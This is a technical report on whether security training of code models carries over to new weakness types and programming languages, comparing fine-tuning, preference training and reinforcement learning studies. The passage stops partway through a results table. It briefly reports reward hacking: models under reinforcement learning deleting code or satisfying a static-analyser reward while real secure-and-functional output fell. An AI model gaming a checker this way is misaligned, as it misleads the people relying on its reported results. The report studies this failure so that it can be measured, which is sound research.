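# Does security training of code models carry over to new weakness types, languages and tasks?

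## How code models are trained for security, and how transfer is measured

Language models write a growing share of the world's software, and some of their code has flaws that an attacker can exploit. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPI* that models that reason at length before answering produce vulnerable code about as often as other models. Researchers therefore give code models a further round of training, called security training, to make them more likely to write secure code. The base model is the model before this round.

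Security training covers a limited list of flaws, a few programming languages and mostly short exercises, but developers will ask the trained model for much more. Transfer means a security gain on weaknesses, languages or kinds of task that the security training did not include.

### Weakness types

The usual vocabulary for security flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. Each entry has a number and describes a category of flaw, here called a weakness type, which can occur in any number of programs. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the flaw arises when a program builds a query out of text from an outsider without making sure that the database will read that text only as data. MITRE's *CWE-89* entry illustrates it with a program that looks up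 items belonging to the logged-in user. In Python, an insecure and a secure version might look like this:

```python
# Insecure: the query is one string, joined from parts
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
           + "' AND itemname = '" + item + "'")

# Secure: a parameterised query
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?",
           (user, item))
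```

Suppose a visitor enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name. In the insecure version, the first quotation mark closes the text field early, and the rest becomes part of the command, adding a condition that is always true. The database then returns everybody's items. In the secure version, the command and the data reach the database separately, so the database searches for an item whose name is the entire input. The two versions behave identically on any input without a quotation mark, so an ordinary functional test may well miss the difference.

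Programmers can also escape special characters by hand or move the query into a stored procedure, but MITRE warns that neither method prevents every attack. A model can therefore write code that looks like a fix but is still vulnerable.

### What each training method learns from

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate given answers. For a task $x$ with answer $y$, training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Wang and colleagues used an automatic filter to pick 1,327 tasks from a general programming dataset, each relevant to at least one CWE. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, list the weaknesses that might arise in each task, draft code and revise it. They then removed the security instructions from the prompts and trained other models on the resulting reasoning and code, so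 that the trained models would go through the same steps unasked. Because the loss contains no insecure answers, a model can learn the difference between secure and insecure code only from the good examples and the reasoning that accompanies them.

Preference training supplies the contrast directly. Each training item holds a task and two answers, one secure and one insecure, and training makes the secure one more likely relative to the other. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced with this loss:

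$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred (secure) answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred (insecure) one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before preference training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the reference count. The score $s(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The loss falls as the secure answer's score rises relative to the insecure one's, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, it can fall even while the secure answer becomes less likely, provided the insecure answer's score drops more.

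Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *PROSEC*. They wrote tasks designed to provoke particular weaknesses, had the target model answer them, and kept the answers that a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, flagged as insecure. The same model then repaired its code using the analyser's findings, and the analyser determined which repairs counted as secure. They trained the model with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, averages log-probabilities over the length of each answer and sets a fixed target margin between the scores of the two answers.

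A model trained on such pairs learns every regular difference between the two answers, including the accidental ones. Xu and colleagues point out that if a call to a function named `sanitize` appears only in repaired code, the model may start to insert it everywhere, even where it breaks a program that only prints text. To counter this, they added a second set of pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the ordinary code is the preferred answer and the security-repaired code is the dispreferred one.

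Reinforcement learning with a security reward needs no answers written in advance. The model writes code, a checker scores it, and training makes higher-scoring code more likely. Several of the security studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which concerned mathematics. For each task the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

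$$
\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}
$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while capping the size of each step and penalizing drift from a reference model. Suppose a checker gives 2 points for secure code and 0 for insecure code, and two of four answers to a task pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the passing answers get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt, so practitioners often draw many more samples per prompt than with other methods.

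If the checker overlooks a weakness in every answer, that weakness does not affect the reward, so training does not directly discourage it. The model can improve on that weakness only through transfer from what it learned elsewhere.

Basic GRPO also gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so if two lines of a hundred make a program secure, all hundred get equal credit. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding the tokens of secure patterns individually. It still penalises a vulnerable answer as a whole, because many vulnerabilities are omissions, such as a missing check. Token-level rewards help the model learn local patterns faster, but they could also make it depend more on the patterns that the designers thought to mark.

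### Checkers

All of this depends on a way to judge whether code is secure. A static analyser such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit applies fixed rules to the text or structure of the code. Analysers give repeatable results and need no working test environment, so they are a natural first choice for building training data. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give three reasons against using them as the reward in reinforcement learning. The rules cover a fixed set of weakness types and languages, so flaws outside that set pass as secure. The more thorough analysers are slow, and each training step may need thousands of verdicts. Many of them also require code that compiles, but the code written in a training exercise is often just a single function.

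Wu and colleagues instead use a vulnerability reward model, a language model trained to judge whether code is vulnerable. Theirs has 8 billion parameters and was trained on existing datasets of vulnerable and repaired code. For each program, the reward model is given the ID number of the weakness that the task was meant to provoke, and it checks only for that weakness. This makes judging easier, but training may not penalize other flaws in the same program. Averaged over four test sets, about 59% of the programs the reward model flagged as vulnerable were vulnerable, and it flagged about 81% of all vulnerable programs.

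An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. In the database example, it would submit the string with the extra quotation mark and check whether the program returns other people's items. CWEval and BaxBench, two common benchmarks in this field, combine such attacks with tests of whether the program does its job. A successful exploit is strong evidence that the program is vulnerable, but a failed one rules out only the attacks that somebody wrote. Writing attacks for tens of thousands of training tasks also takes a lot of work. The three kinds of checker can give different results for the same program, so a security score depends on the checker as well as the model.

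### What can change between training and test

A model can meet something new in four respects:

| What changes | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness type | SQL injection | Buffer overflow |
| Programming language | Python | Java |
| Size of task | One function | A whole server application, or a change to an existing project |
| Checker | Static analyser | Exploit test |

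Weakness type, language and task tend to change together, which makes it hard to tell why a model transfers poorly. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, are far more common in C and C++ than in Python. If a model is trained on injection flaws in Python and tested on memory flaws in C, both the weakness type and the language change, and either could cause a poor result. Larger tasks add a similar problem, because a model that cannot build a working server will score badly on them however well it has learned to avoid security flaws.

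### Separate weakness groups

The basic test of transfer is to hold some weakness types out of training and evaluate the model on them afterwards. The held-out types must be separate from the training types, and different CWE numbers do not guarantee this, because the CWE catalogue is a hierarchy whose entries overlap.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines four levels of weakness. A pillar is a broad theme, a class is an abstract kind of mistake that is usually independent of any language, a base weakness has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it, and a variant is tied to a particular language or technology. In MITRE's *Complete Weakness Hierarchy*, for example, the pillar CWE-707 (improper neutralisation) includes the class CWE-74 (injection), which includes the base weakness CWE-79 (cross-site scripting), in which a web page includes a visitor's text in a way that makes other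 people's browsers run it as a script. The variant CWE-80 is the same mistake with script-related HTML tags. Training on CWE-79 and testing on CWE-80 would therefore be a weak test of transfer, because the two weaknesses are nearly the same.

Weakness types that are less closely related can still have the same fix. CWE-78, operating-system command injection, also descends from CWE-74. MITRE's catalogue view for classifying published vulnerabilities places SQL injection under CWE-74 too, although its research view lists a different parent, CWE-943. Command injection, SQL injection and cross-site scripting all come from letting data act as instructions. A model that learned this from one of them could apply it to the others, which would be useful but only a modest test of generality.

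Some CWE entries have several parents, so even dividing the tree by branch does not put every weakness in a single group. One weakness can also cause another, which MITRE calls a chain. For example, an integer overflow (CWE-190) in calculating how much memory to reserve can lead to a buffer overflow (CWE-120). Training a model on integer overflows could therefore reduce buffer overflows without giving it a broader understanding of memory safety. A split between whole families, such as injection and memory safety, is easier to defend than a split by CWE number, though researchers still need to check for chains.

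Held-out weaknesses must be kept out of everything used in security training. In Wang and colleagues' method, the stronger model lists candidate weaknesses for each task, some of which may not apply. Reasoning text from an injection task can therefore mention a memory weakness, and a filter that checks only the task's label will miss it. In reinforcement learning, a checker that penalises held-out weaknesses also breaks the separation. These experiments cannot remove what the base model learned from its original training on public code, so "held out" means only absent from the security training, and a gain may come from knowledge that the model already had but seldom used.

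### The other requirements of a clean test

Measuring the effect of security training requires comparing the trained model with its base model on the same tasks, with the same prompt. Security training often brings other benefits, such as practice with a benchmark's format, and the resulting gains can be mistaken for better security. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with BaxBench, whose tasks require complete server applications. Their original models produced too little working code for a meaningful measurement, so they first trained the models on the benchmark's format and used these adapted models as the base. The measured effect therefore excludes the gain from learning the format.

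The test also needs a different checker from the one used in training, or the result may show only that the model has learned to satisfy that checker. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained two versions of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and six different security rewards, each combined with the share of functional tests that the code passed. When the security part came only from a static analyser, or only from a model trained to score code security, much less of the rise in training reward carried over to a separate measure of code that was both correct and secure. In the smaller model, that measure eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The comparison between rewards favours FALCON, the paper's own method, so it calls for the usual caution. The divergence between reward and outcome is still informative,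 because the reward alone would have indicated steady progress.

Lastly, testers must measure security and functionality on the same answers. Two figures matter. The secure-and-functional rate is the share of all answers that both work and are secure. The secure share of working code leaves out the answers that do not work and asks how many of the rest are secure. Wang and colleagues call them FUNCSEC and SECRATIO. They are linked by a simple identity:

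$$
\text{secure-and-functional rate} = \text{share of answers that work} \times \text{secure share of working code}
$$

The secure-and-functional rate can never exceed the secure share, but the two can change by very different amounts. On BaxBench, averaged over four models, the training by Wang and colleagues raised the secure share by 23.3 percentage points and the secure-and-functional rate by 2.3. This could happen if one answer in ten worked both before and after training, or if the models wrote safer code that worked less often. Which of these happened can't be determined from the two averages alone. Some studies instead report a composite, such as the Effective Safety Rate in Wu and colleagues, which weights the share of safe answers by their functional correctness.

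### The transfer ratio

This report defines the transfer ratio as the gain on held-out cases divided by the gain on trained cases, both in percentage points over the same base model. The ratio helps compare experiments of different sizes.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Before security training, a model's secure-and-functional rate is 40% on the weakness types chosen for training and 40% on those held out. Afterwards it is 70% on the trained types and 50% on the held-out types:

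$$
\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{50 - 40}{70 - 40} = \frac{10}{30} = \frac{1}{3}
$$

A third of the improvement carried over to the held-out cases. The ratio would be 1 if training helped both the trained and held-out cases equally, 0 if it helped only the trained cases, and negative if the held-out cases got worse while the trained ones improved.

The ratio is hard to interpret without the raw rates. If the held-out types had started at 90%, even flawless code could have raised the rate by only 10 points, so the ratio could not have exceeded one third. Small test sets are a bigger problem. With 100 held-out tasks and one answer to each, a rise from 40% to 50% has a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets of answers are independent. The 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +24 points, which is compatible with both no transfer and a ratio of 0.8. When the gain on trained types is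 small, dividing by it magnifies the noise and makes the ratio very unreliable.

### How broken code can look secure

A program that does nothing is hard to attack, so counting broken code as secure can distort a result. A second invented example, with 100 answers before training and 100 after, shows how large the distortion can be. It assumes that an analyser finds every flaw in the working code and none in the broken code.

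| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 40 | 35 |
| Works but is insecure | 40 | 15 |
| Does not work | 20 | 50 |
| Answers in which the analyser finds no flaw | 60% | 85% |
| Secure share of working code | 50% | 70% |
| Secure-and-functional rate | 40% | 35% |

The model has improved by 25 points as measured by the analyser, and the share of working code that is secure has risen by 20 points. But the model now produces code that is both working and secure less often than before, which only the last row shows.

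Xu and colleagues varied the proportion of ordinary-task pairs in their training mixture. When these pairs made up a tenth of the mixture, the share of vulnerable code fell from 41% in the original model to about 6%, but the share of ordinary programming tasks the model solved also fell, from 43% to 15%. With seven tenths, 26% of the code was vulnerable and the model solved 45% of the tasks. The researchers measured security and functionality on different sets of tasks, so the figures can't be used to work out how many of the secure answers worked. In a small pilot evaluation, *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports that the analyser Bandit found no problems in any of the generated code, but only 60% of the code was syntactically valid and 5% passed at least one functional test. Because so little of the code worked, the Bandit result is almost no evidence of security.

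Reinforcement learning can push a model toward deleting code, because that is an easy way to satisfy a checker that looks only for flaws. Some designs therefore add a functional score to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* uses a weighted sum, $R = \alpha R_{\text{func}} + \beta R_{\text{sec}}$, with partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something. Wu and colleagues judged functional tests too resource-intensive for their 24,000 training prompts, so they compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt. An answer gets full marks for length if it has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, and further credit if its syntactic structure is similar. Empty code then loses more on length than it gains for being safe. This comparison can miss errors, since a program can keep its length and structure and still return the wrong result.

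## Experiments that keep some weakness types out of training

Early experiments found that security training helped with the weaknesses in the training data and did little for others. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev introduced SVEN in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023). It gave existing code-completion models extra training on vulnerable programs and their repaired versions. He and Vechev inspected the data by hand because many changes in a repair have nothing to do with security. This made the labels more accurate, but the dataset covered only nine weakness types in two languages.

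In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) used their new training method, SafeCoder, to train two small models, once with SVEN's data alone and once with a larger dataset of 25 weakness types in six languages. On 60 coding scenarios, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 63% of the time with no security training, 74% with SVEN's data and 92% with the larger dataset. For Phi-2, SVEN's data made no real difference (70% before, 69% after), while the larger dataset raised the rate to 91%. A breakdown by scenario shows that training with SVEN's data alone gave poor results on the weakness types that data lacks. The larger dataset also added four languages and several hundred examples, so the missing weakness types may not explain the whole gap.

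### SafeCoder on untrained weaknesses

To build the larger dataset, He and colleagues searched 145 million GitHub commits (recorded changes to code) for fixes to security flaws. They kept a fix only if CodeQL found a flaw before the change and none after it. With SVEN's data added, the dataset had 1,268 pairs of insecure and secure programs.

The two programs in a pair are mostly identical. In one pair, a function creates a key for RSA encryption, and the insecure version asks for 1,024 bits where the secure one asks for 2,048. SafeCoder trains only on the tokens that differ, which make up about 9% of a program on average. If $m_t$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, $i$ is the instruction and $o$ is the program, the two losses are

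$$
\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m^{\text{sec}}_t \log P(o^{\text{sec}}_t \mid o^{\text{sec}}_{<t}, i), \qquad
\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^{\text{vul}}_t \log\big(1 - P(o^{\text{vul}}_t \mid o^{\text{vul}}_{<t}, i)\big)
$$

In the example, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}$ makes "2048" more likely at that point in the program and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}$ makes "1024" less likely. The researchers mixed these examples with ordinary instructions in a single training run so that the model would also learn general skills.

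The transfer test uses scenarios from the SVEN paper with weakness types that do not occur in SafeCoder's training data. The table compares models given the same instruction training with and without SafeCoder. The figures are the percentage of secure code among programs that parse or compile, and the transfer ratios are calculated from them.

| Model | Trained types | Untrained types | Transfer ratio |
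|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 → 92.1 | 61.4 → 57.4 | −0.14 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 → 91.2 | 49.3 → 50.4 | 0.04 |
| Phi-2 | 69.9 → 90.9 | 63.3 → 62.8 | −0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 → 89.6 | 57.7 → 67.4 | 0.37 |

On average, the models gained 25 points on trained types and less than 2 on untrained ones. He et al. concluded that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly across weakness types. Mistral-7B gained nearly 10 points on untrained types, but the other three models' changes were close to zero or negative, so its gain could easily be chance.

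A change of checker can't explain the poor transfer, because CodeQL both selected SafeCoder's own training pairs and graded the answers. The training loss is a more likely explanation, though the researchers did not test it. A model that learns to write a larger number in a call to an encryption library has learned nothing that would help it check the length of a buffer.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

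*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) also concentrates training on the places where code becomes insecure, but it uses bad examples that the model itself generates. Its method, Tree-like Self-Play, is a form of preference training.

Chen and colleagues started with secure code, taking 1,353 repaired functions from DiverseVul, a dataset of C and C++ code from 797 software projects. A language model then marked the risk points in each function, the lines where a less careful version would introduce a flaw. For example, a call to `strncpy`, a C function that copies text up to a maximum length, is a risk point because a careless programmer might instead use `strcpy`, which copies everything and can write past the end of the buffer. Two security experts labelled a sample by hand, and the model's labels agreed with theirs almost as well as the experts agreed with each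 other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Next, the researchers cut each function off just before a risk point and let the model being trained write the rest. In one of their examples, the secure code calls a cryptographic function and stops if the call fails. A continuation that ignores the result would let the program carry on with an incomplete message. The original function and the model's continuation form a preference pair, with the original preferred. A function with three risk points gives three pairs.

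For a task $x$, a secure program $y$ with a set of risk points $V$, and a continuation $y'_v$ from risk point $v$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-[f(y) - f(y'_v)]}\right)\right], \qquad f(y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}
$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the version that generated the continuations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the update. Because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, each term is the DPO loss with the previous version of the model as the reference. After each round, the newly trained model becomes the reference and generates new continuations, so the bad examples reflect the mistakes the model still makes.

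The two programs in a comparison are identical up to the risk point, so the probabilities of that shared text cancel out of $f(y) - f(y'_v)$, and only the text from the risk point onward affects the loss. This focuses training on security without SafeCoder's token masks, but less tightly than SafeCoder does, because the continuation can run to the end of the function and later differences unrelated to security also affect the loss.

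The published algorithm also adds every continuation to the training pairs without checking that it is insecure. If the model writes a safe continuation, training still makes it less likely. Some of the effect could therefore come from teaching the model to write like the DiverseVul programmers in general. As a control for this, Chen and colleagues included an ordinary self-play method, in which the model learns to prefer the dataset's code over its own without using risk points.

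### Results on 40 unseen weakness types

For the transfer test, Chen and colleagues trained on 110 weakness types and tested on 40 others. They counted the vulnerabilities in each model's answers, so lower is better:

| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-play without risk points | Tree-like Self-Play | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 | −47% |
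| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 | −14% |

Tree-like Self-Play has the lowest count for every model, and the control did worse each time, which suggests that the risk points matter. The abstract reports a 24.5% reduction in unseen categories, which is close to the mean of the three models' percentage falls, 24.6%, but no single model's fall was near that figure. The count for CodeLlama, the oldest of the three, nearly halved, while the counts for the two Qwen models fell by about 13%. The introduction's larger figure, 32%, matches CodeLlama's fall from 50 to 34, which is measured against the fine-tuned model. Transfer is a gain over the base model, so the 32% overstates the general result.

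The improvements in the Qwen models are small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues also report that the number of files containing vulnerabilities fell from 26 to 21 for the 7B Qwen model, from 29 to 27 for the 3B Qwen model, and from 51 to 27 for CodeLlama. If the test had 150 programs, as one passage of the paper indicates, the Qwen falls are about 3 and 1 percentage points, each with a standard error of more than 4 points if the two sets of answers are independent. CodeLlama's fall is 16 points, with a standard error of about 5, and is hard to attribute to chance.

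Supervised fine-tuning on secure code nearly doubled the count for the 7B Qwen model, from 30 to 58. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model memorised particular fixes. But the base model may have been writing a lot of incomplete or broken code, and a checker can find more weaknesses once a model writes complete programs. The same fine-tuning raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 52% to 73%, while Tree-like Self-Play raised it only to 55%. The researchers did not test whether the C and C++ answers worked, so the share of answers that were both secure and functional is unknown for all of the methods.

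It is also unclear what the test contained. Chen and colleagues' dataset description says the test has 150 samples from DiverseVul, covering 40 weakness types absent from training. Their results section instead says it covers all 40 types in "CodeQL's standard benchmark", a list of important weaknesses across many languages. That list could overlap with the training types. The first description seems more likely, because DiverseVul covers 150 weakness types in total, which matches the 110 in training plus the 40 in the test.

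The checker was probably a language model. Chen and colleagues used CodeQL for Python, but they found C and C++ code too difficult to compile at scale, so they had what they call "a highly capable LLM" judge it. They do not name the checker for the unseen-type test, and the mention of CodeQL's benchmark leaves some doubt. They give no accuracy figures for the language model judge, although they did check its counterpart that marked the risk points. Such judges can make many mistakes, as Wu and colleagues' reward model did, and errors on that scale could hide or create a difference of four or five vulnerabilities.

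The training signal may have included some of the 40 types even if the list of training types did not. The language model that marked the risk points looked for any weakness that could arise in a function and gave each point its own CWE number. A function that DiverseVul files under a trained type could therefore have had risk points for a held-out type, and Chen and colleagues do not describe removing them. They also do not describe separating related weaknesses, such as the several kinds of buffer error in DiverseVul.

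Calculating a transfer ratio would require a comparable result for the 110 weakness types used in training. The ordinary C and C++ test might have provided one, but the paper reports the same CodeLlama counts for that test and for its test on other programming languages, so it is unclear which test the counts come from.

### Swapping injection and memory safety

Wang and colleagues handled related weaknesses more carefully. Their method, SecPI, is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning and code, so it serves as a comparison with preference training and security rewards. They first sorted related weaknesses from their training data and the CWEval benchmark into two groups by hand. The injection group has 27 types, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal (where an attacker gets a program to open files it shouldn't). The memory-safety group has 15, including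 buffer overflows, integer overflows and excessive memory allocation.

They then trained QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, on one group of weakness types and tested it on the other, then did the reverse. They used a task for training only if all its listed weaknesses belonged to the training group. CWEval grades code with exploit tests, so the grades did not depend on a static analyser or a language model's judgement.

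This split is much stricter than one by CWE number, but it does not fully separate the held-out weaknesses from the training data. The memory-safety group includes improper validation of an array index (CWE-129), which is a special case of improper input validation (CWE-20) in the injection group. The stronger model's reasoning may also mention held-out weaknesses.

The training data was entirely in Python, so a model trained on injection and tested on memory errors in C was also being tested on a new language, which makes a gain in this direction more impressive. Python manages memory automatically, but a program can still allocate too much memory or loop forever, and the memory-safety group includes both problems. Training on that group may therefore have consisted largely of limiting sizes and checking inputs, which is closer to ordinary validation than the name "memory safety" suggests.

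Wang and colleagues report the following results on the held-out group, with the gain over the untrained model in brackets:

| | Trained on injection, tested on memory safety | Trained on memory safety, tested on injection |
|---|---|---|
| Secure-and-functional rate | 73.3% (+8.9) | 89.3% (+24.8) |
| Secure share of working code | 51.3% (+26.0) | 68.8% (+39.3) |

The abstract gives the gain on memory safety as 9.9%, but the table gives 8.9 points. A more serious error is that the secure-and-functional rate is higher than the secure share of working code in both columns, which is impossible.

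Swapped row labels would be the simplest explanation, but correcting them makes the table conflict with the paper's main results, even though it no longer breaks the rule. Before training, 25.3% of the memory-safety answers would have been both working and secure, and 64.4% of the working answers would have been secure. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that only 39% of the answers worked. The same calculation gives 46% for injection, but about 84% for the untrained model across the whole of CWEval. These figures are compatible only if the two groups make up at most about 30% of the benchmark, even assuming the model produced working code for every other task. So small a share seems unlikely for two such common families of weakness.

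Swapping the rows would also make the gains in the secure-and-functional rate 26.0 and 39.3 points, much more than the 14.0 points that the full training data achieved on the whole benchmark. The numbers themselves may therefore be wrong, and they cannot be corrected without the underlying answers. All four changes are positive, so the experiment still supports some transfer between the two groups, but the size of the effect is unknown. Wang and colleagues also do not report the gain on the group used for training, so a transfer ratio could not be calculated even with correct figures.

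Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain why SecPI might transfer where SafeCoder didn't. They applied the same method to an equally large set of ordinary programming tasks that their filter had classified as irrelevant to security. Training on these tasks raised the secure share of QwQ 32B's working code on CWEval by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 points for the security-relevant tasks. The secure-and-functional rate rose by 7.6 points, compared with 14.0. Most of the improvement in the secure share therefore did not depend on security-relevant tasks. The training seems to have taught the model to check for any weakness it could already identify.

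Even the ordinary tasks came with reasoning about possible weaknesses, as instructed in the prompt, so the test did not remove all security content. The kind of task also mattered. When Wang and colleagues used competitive-programming puzzles, the secure share rose by only 7.5 points and the secure-and-functional rate fell by 2.3 points.

SafeCoder and SecPI train models to imitate or avoid given text, and Tree-like Self-Play trains them on ranked pairs. None of the three uses reinforcement learning with a security reward, so their results do not show how well that kind of training carries over to weaknesses the reward does not cover. The difference between SafeCoder's and SecPI's results is hard to attribute to the training method alone, since SecPI started from a much larger model that already reasoned before answering.

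### Guidance without training

A model can also improve on unfamiliar weaknesses without being retrained. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) adds security guidance to the prompt instead. The guidance comes from 704 of SafeCoder's pairs of insecure and secure programs in Python, C and C++. For each weakness type, a language model summarised the repairs into short general rules, such as replacing an unsafe function for loading files with its safe version. An automatic procedure also cut each example to the lines relevant to the repair, which removed about four fifths of the code.

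When RESCUE receives a task, the model writes a draft and describes what could go wrong. The system compares its stored material with the draft, the description and the library functions that the draft calls. It picks the weakness types that match best, then the most relevant secure example. The model writes its final answer with that example and the rules for those weakness types in the prompt. If a task involves a weakness that the store doesn't cover, the system can still retrieve advice on a similar one. It leaves out matches that score too low.

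Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE on CodeGuard+, a benchmark with functional tests and CodeQL checks for each task. RESCUE's store covered the weakness types of 52 tasks but not those of the other 42. The table gives the percentage-point change in the secure-and-functional rate compared with the same model without guidance.

| Model | Covered types | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +9.9 | +0.9 |
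| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +20.2 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +8.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Mean | +8.7 | +3.9 |

The ratio of the two means is 0.45, higher than any of the four ratios for SafeCoder, but it is only a rough figure. The ratio is 0.09 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 0.74 for DeepSeek-V3, while Llama improved only on the unseen types, so its ratio is not meaningful. The results for all five models also come from the same 42 unseen tasks, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could shift every result in the same direction.

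Shi and Zhang suggest three reasons for the gain on unseen types. Some of these types closely resemble covered ones, such as different kinds of buffer overflow. Many security rules apply to more than one weakness. Security advice may also prompt a model to use knowledge from its original training that it would otherwise leave unused. "Unseen" is a weaker description here than in SecPI's swap because they separated the types by CWE number rather than by family, so an unseen type can be similar to a covered one.

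In RESCUE, advice about other weaknesses added about 4 points without changing the model, so a similar gain after security training need not mean that the model has learned anything new about the unseen weaknesses. Training may only have made it more likely to take security into account.

Shi and Zhang also compared RESCUE with SafeCoder on three of the models, using SafeCoder's dataset for both. SafeCoder raised the share of code that passed the CodeQL checks by an average of 7.3 points but lowered the share that passed the functional tests by 7.9, so the secure-and-functional rate rose by only 1.5 points. RESCUE raised that rate by 7.3 points on the same models. These averages combine covered and unseen weaknesses, and Shi and Zhang trained the SafeCoder models themselves for comparison with their own method. The drop in working code is still a reason for caution about the original SafeCoder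 results, because He and colleagues measured security and functionality on separate sets of tasks.

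## Experiments that change the programming language

Transfer to a new programming language is harder to test than transfer to a new weakness type, because changing the language often changes the weaknesses too. Some weaknesses occur in nearly every language, while others exist only because of how one language handles memory, numbers or errors.

### Shared and language-bound weaknesses

Weak randomness (CWE-338) is a shared weakness. Suppose a website emails a link with a secret token to anyone who needs to reset a password. Ordinary random-number functions produce values that look random, but an attacker who has seen enough of them can calculate the next ones and forge a link. Python and JavaScript each have an ordinary function and a secure one:

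```python
# Python
token = f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"     # insecure
token = secrets.token_hex(16)                 # secure
```

```javascript
// JavaScript (Node.js)
token = Math.random().toString(16).slice(2);      // insecure
token = crypto.randomBytes(16).toString("hex");   // secure
```

Using a predictable random number generator for a secret value is the same mistake in Python and JavaScript, but the function names are different. If a model has only learned to write `secrets` instead of `random` in Python, that doesn't help it in JavaScript. This is a particular concern with SafeCoder, because it trains only on the tokens that a repair changes. If a model has instead learned to avoid values an attacker could predict, it can apply that in any language where it can already produce the secure function.

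Injection and path traversal are also common to many languages. In any of them, the programmer has to keep external input separate from commands and check that a requested file is inside the permitted folder.

Manual memory errors are at the other extreme. A C program reserves and releases memory explicitly. If it keeps using a block after releasing it (CWE-416, use after free), it may read or overwrite data that another part of the program has since stored there. Python, JavaScript and Go release memory automatically once nothing refers to it, so ordinary code in those languages can't contain this flaw. Training a model to avoid it in C therefore can't directly make the model's Python safer.

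Many other mistakes are possible in several languages but have different consequences:

| Mistake | C | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading past the end of an array | May return neighbouring memory | Raises an exception | Returns `undefined` | Usually stops the program |
| Calculating an integer too large for its type | Wraps around or behaves unpredictably | Does not arise, because integers grow as needed | Loses precision above 2⁵³ | Wraps around |
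| Ignoring a failed call | The program carries on | An exception usually stops the program | An exception usually stops the program | The program carries on |

The last row shows that transfer can depend on the pair of languages. A model that learned in C to check whether each call succeeded could usefully do the same in Go, where functions also report errors as ordinary return values. These checks would matter much less in Python.

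A clean test of transfer between languages would leave one language out of training, use the same weakness types in every language, and score weaknesses shared across languages separately from those specific to particular languages.

### From C and C++ to four other languages

Chen and colleagues claim that Tree-like Self-Play, their preference-training method, transfers from C and C++ to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. They took models trained only on C and C++ and gave them tasks in the other four languages. GPT-4o had written the tasks by describing programs from SafeCoder's dataset. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities in the answers, so lower is better:

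| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-play without risk points | Tree-like Self-Play | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 103 | 94 | −18% |
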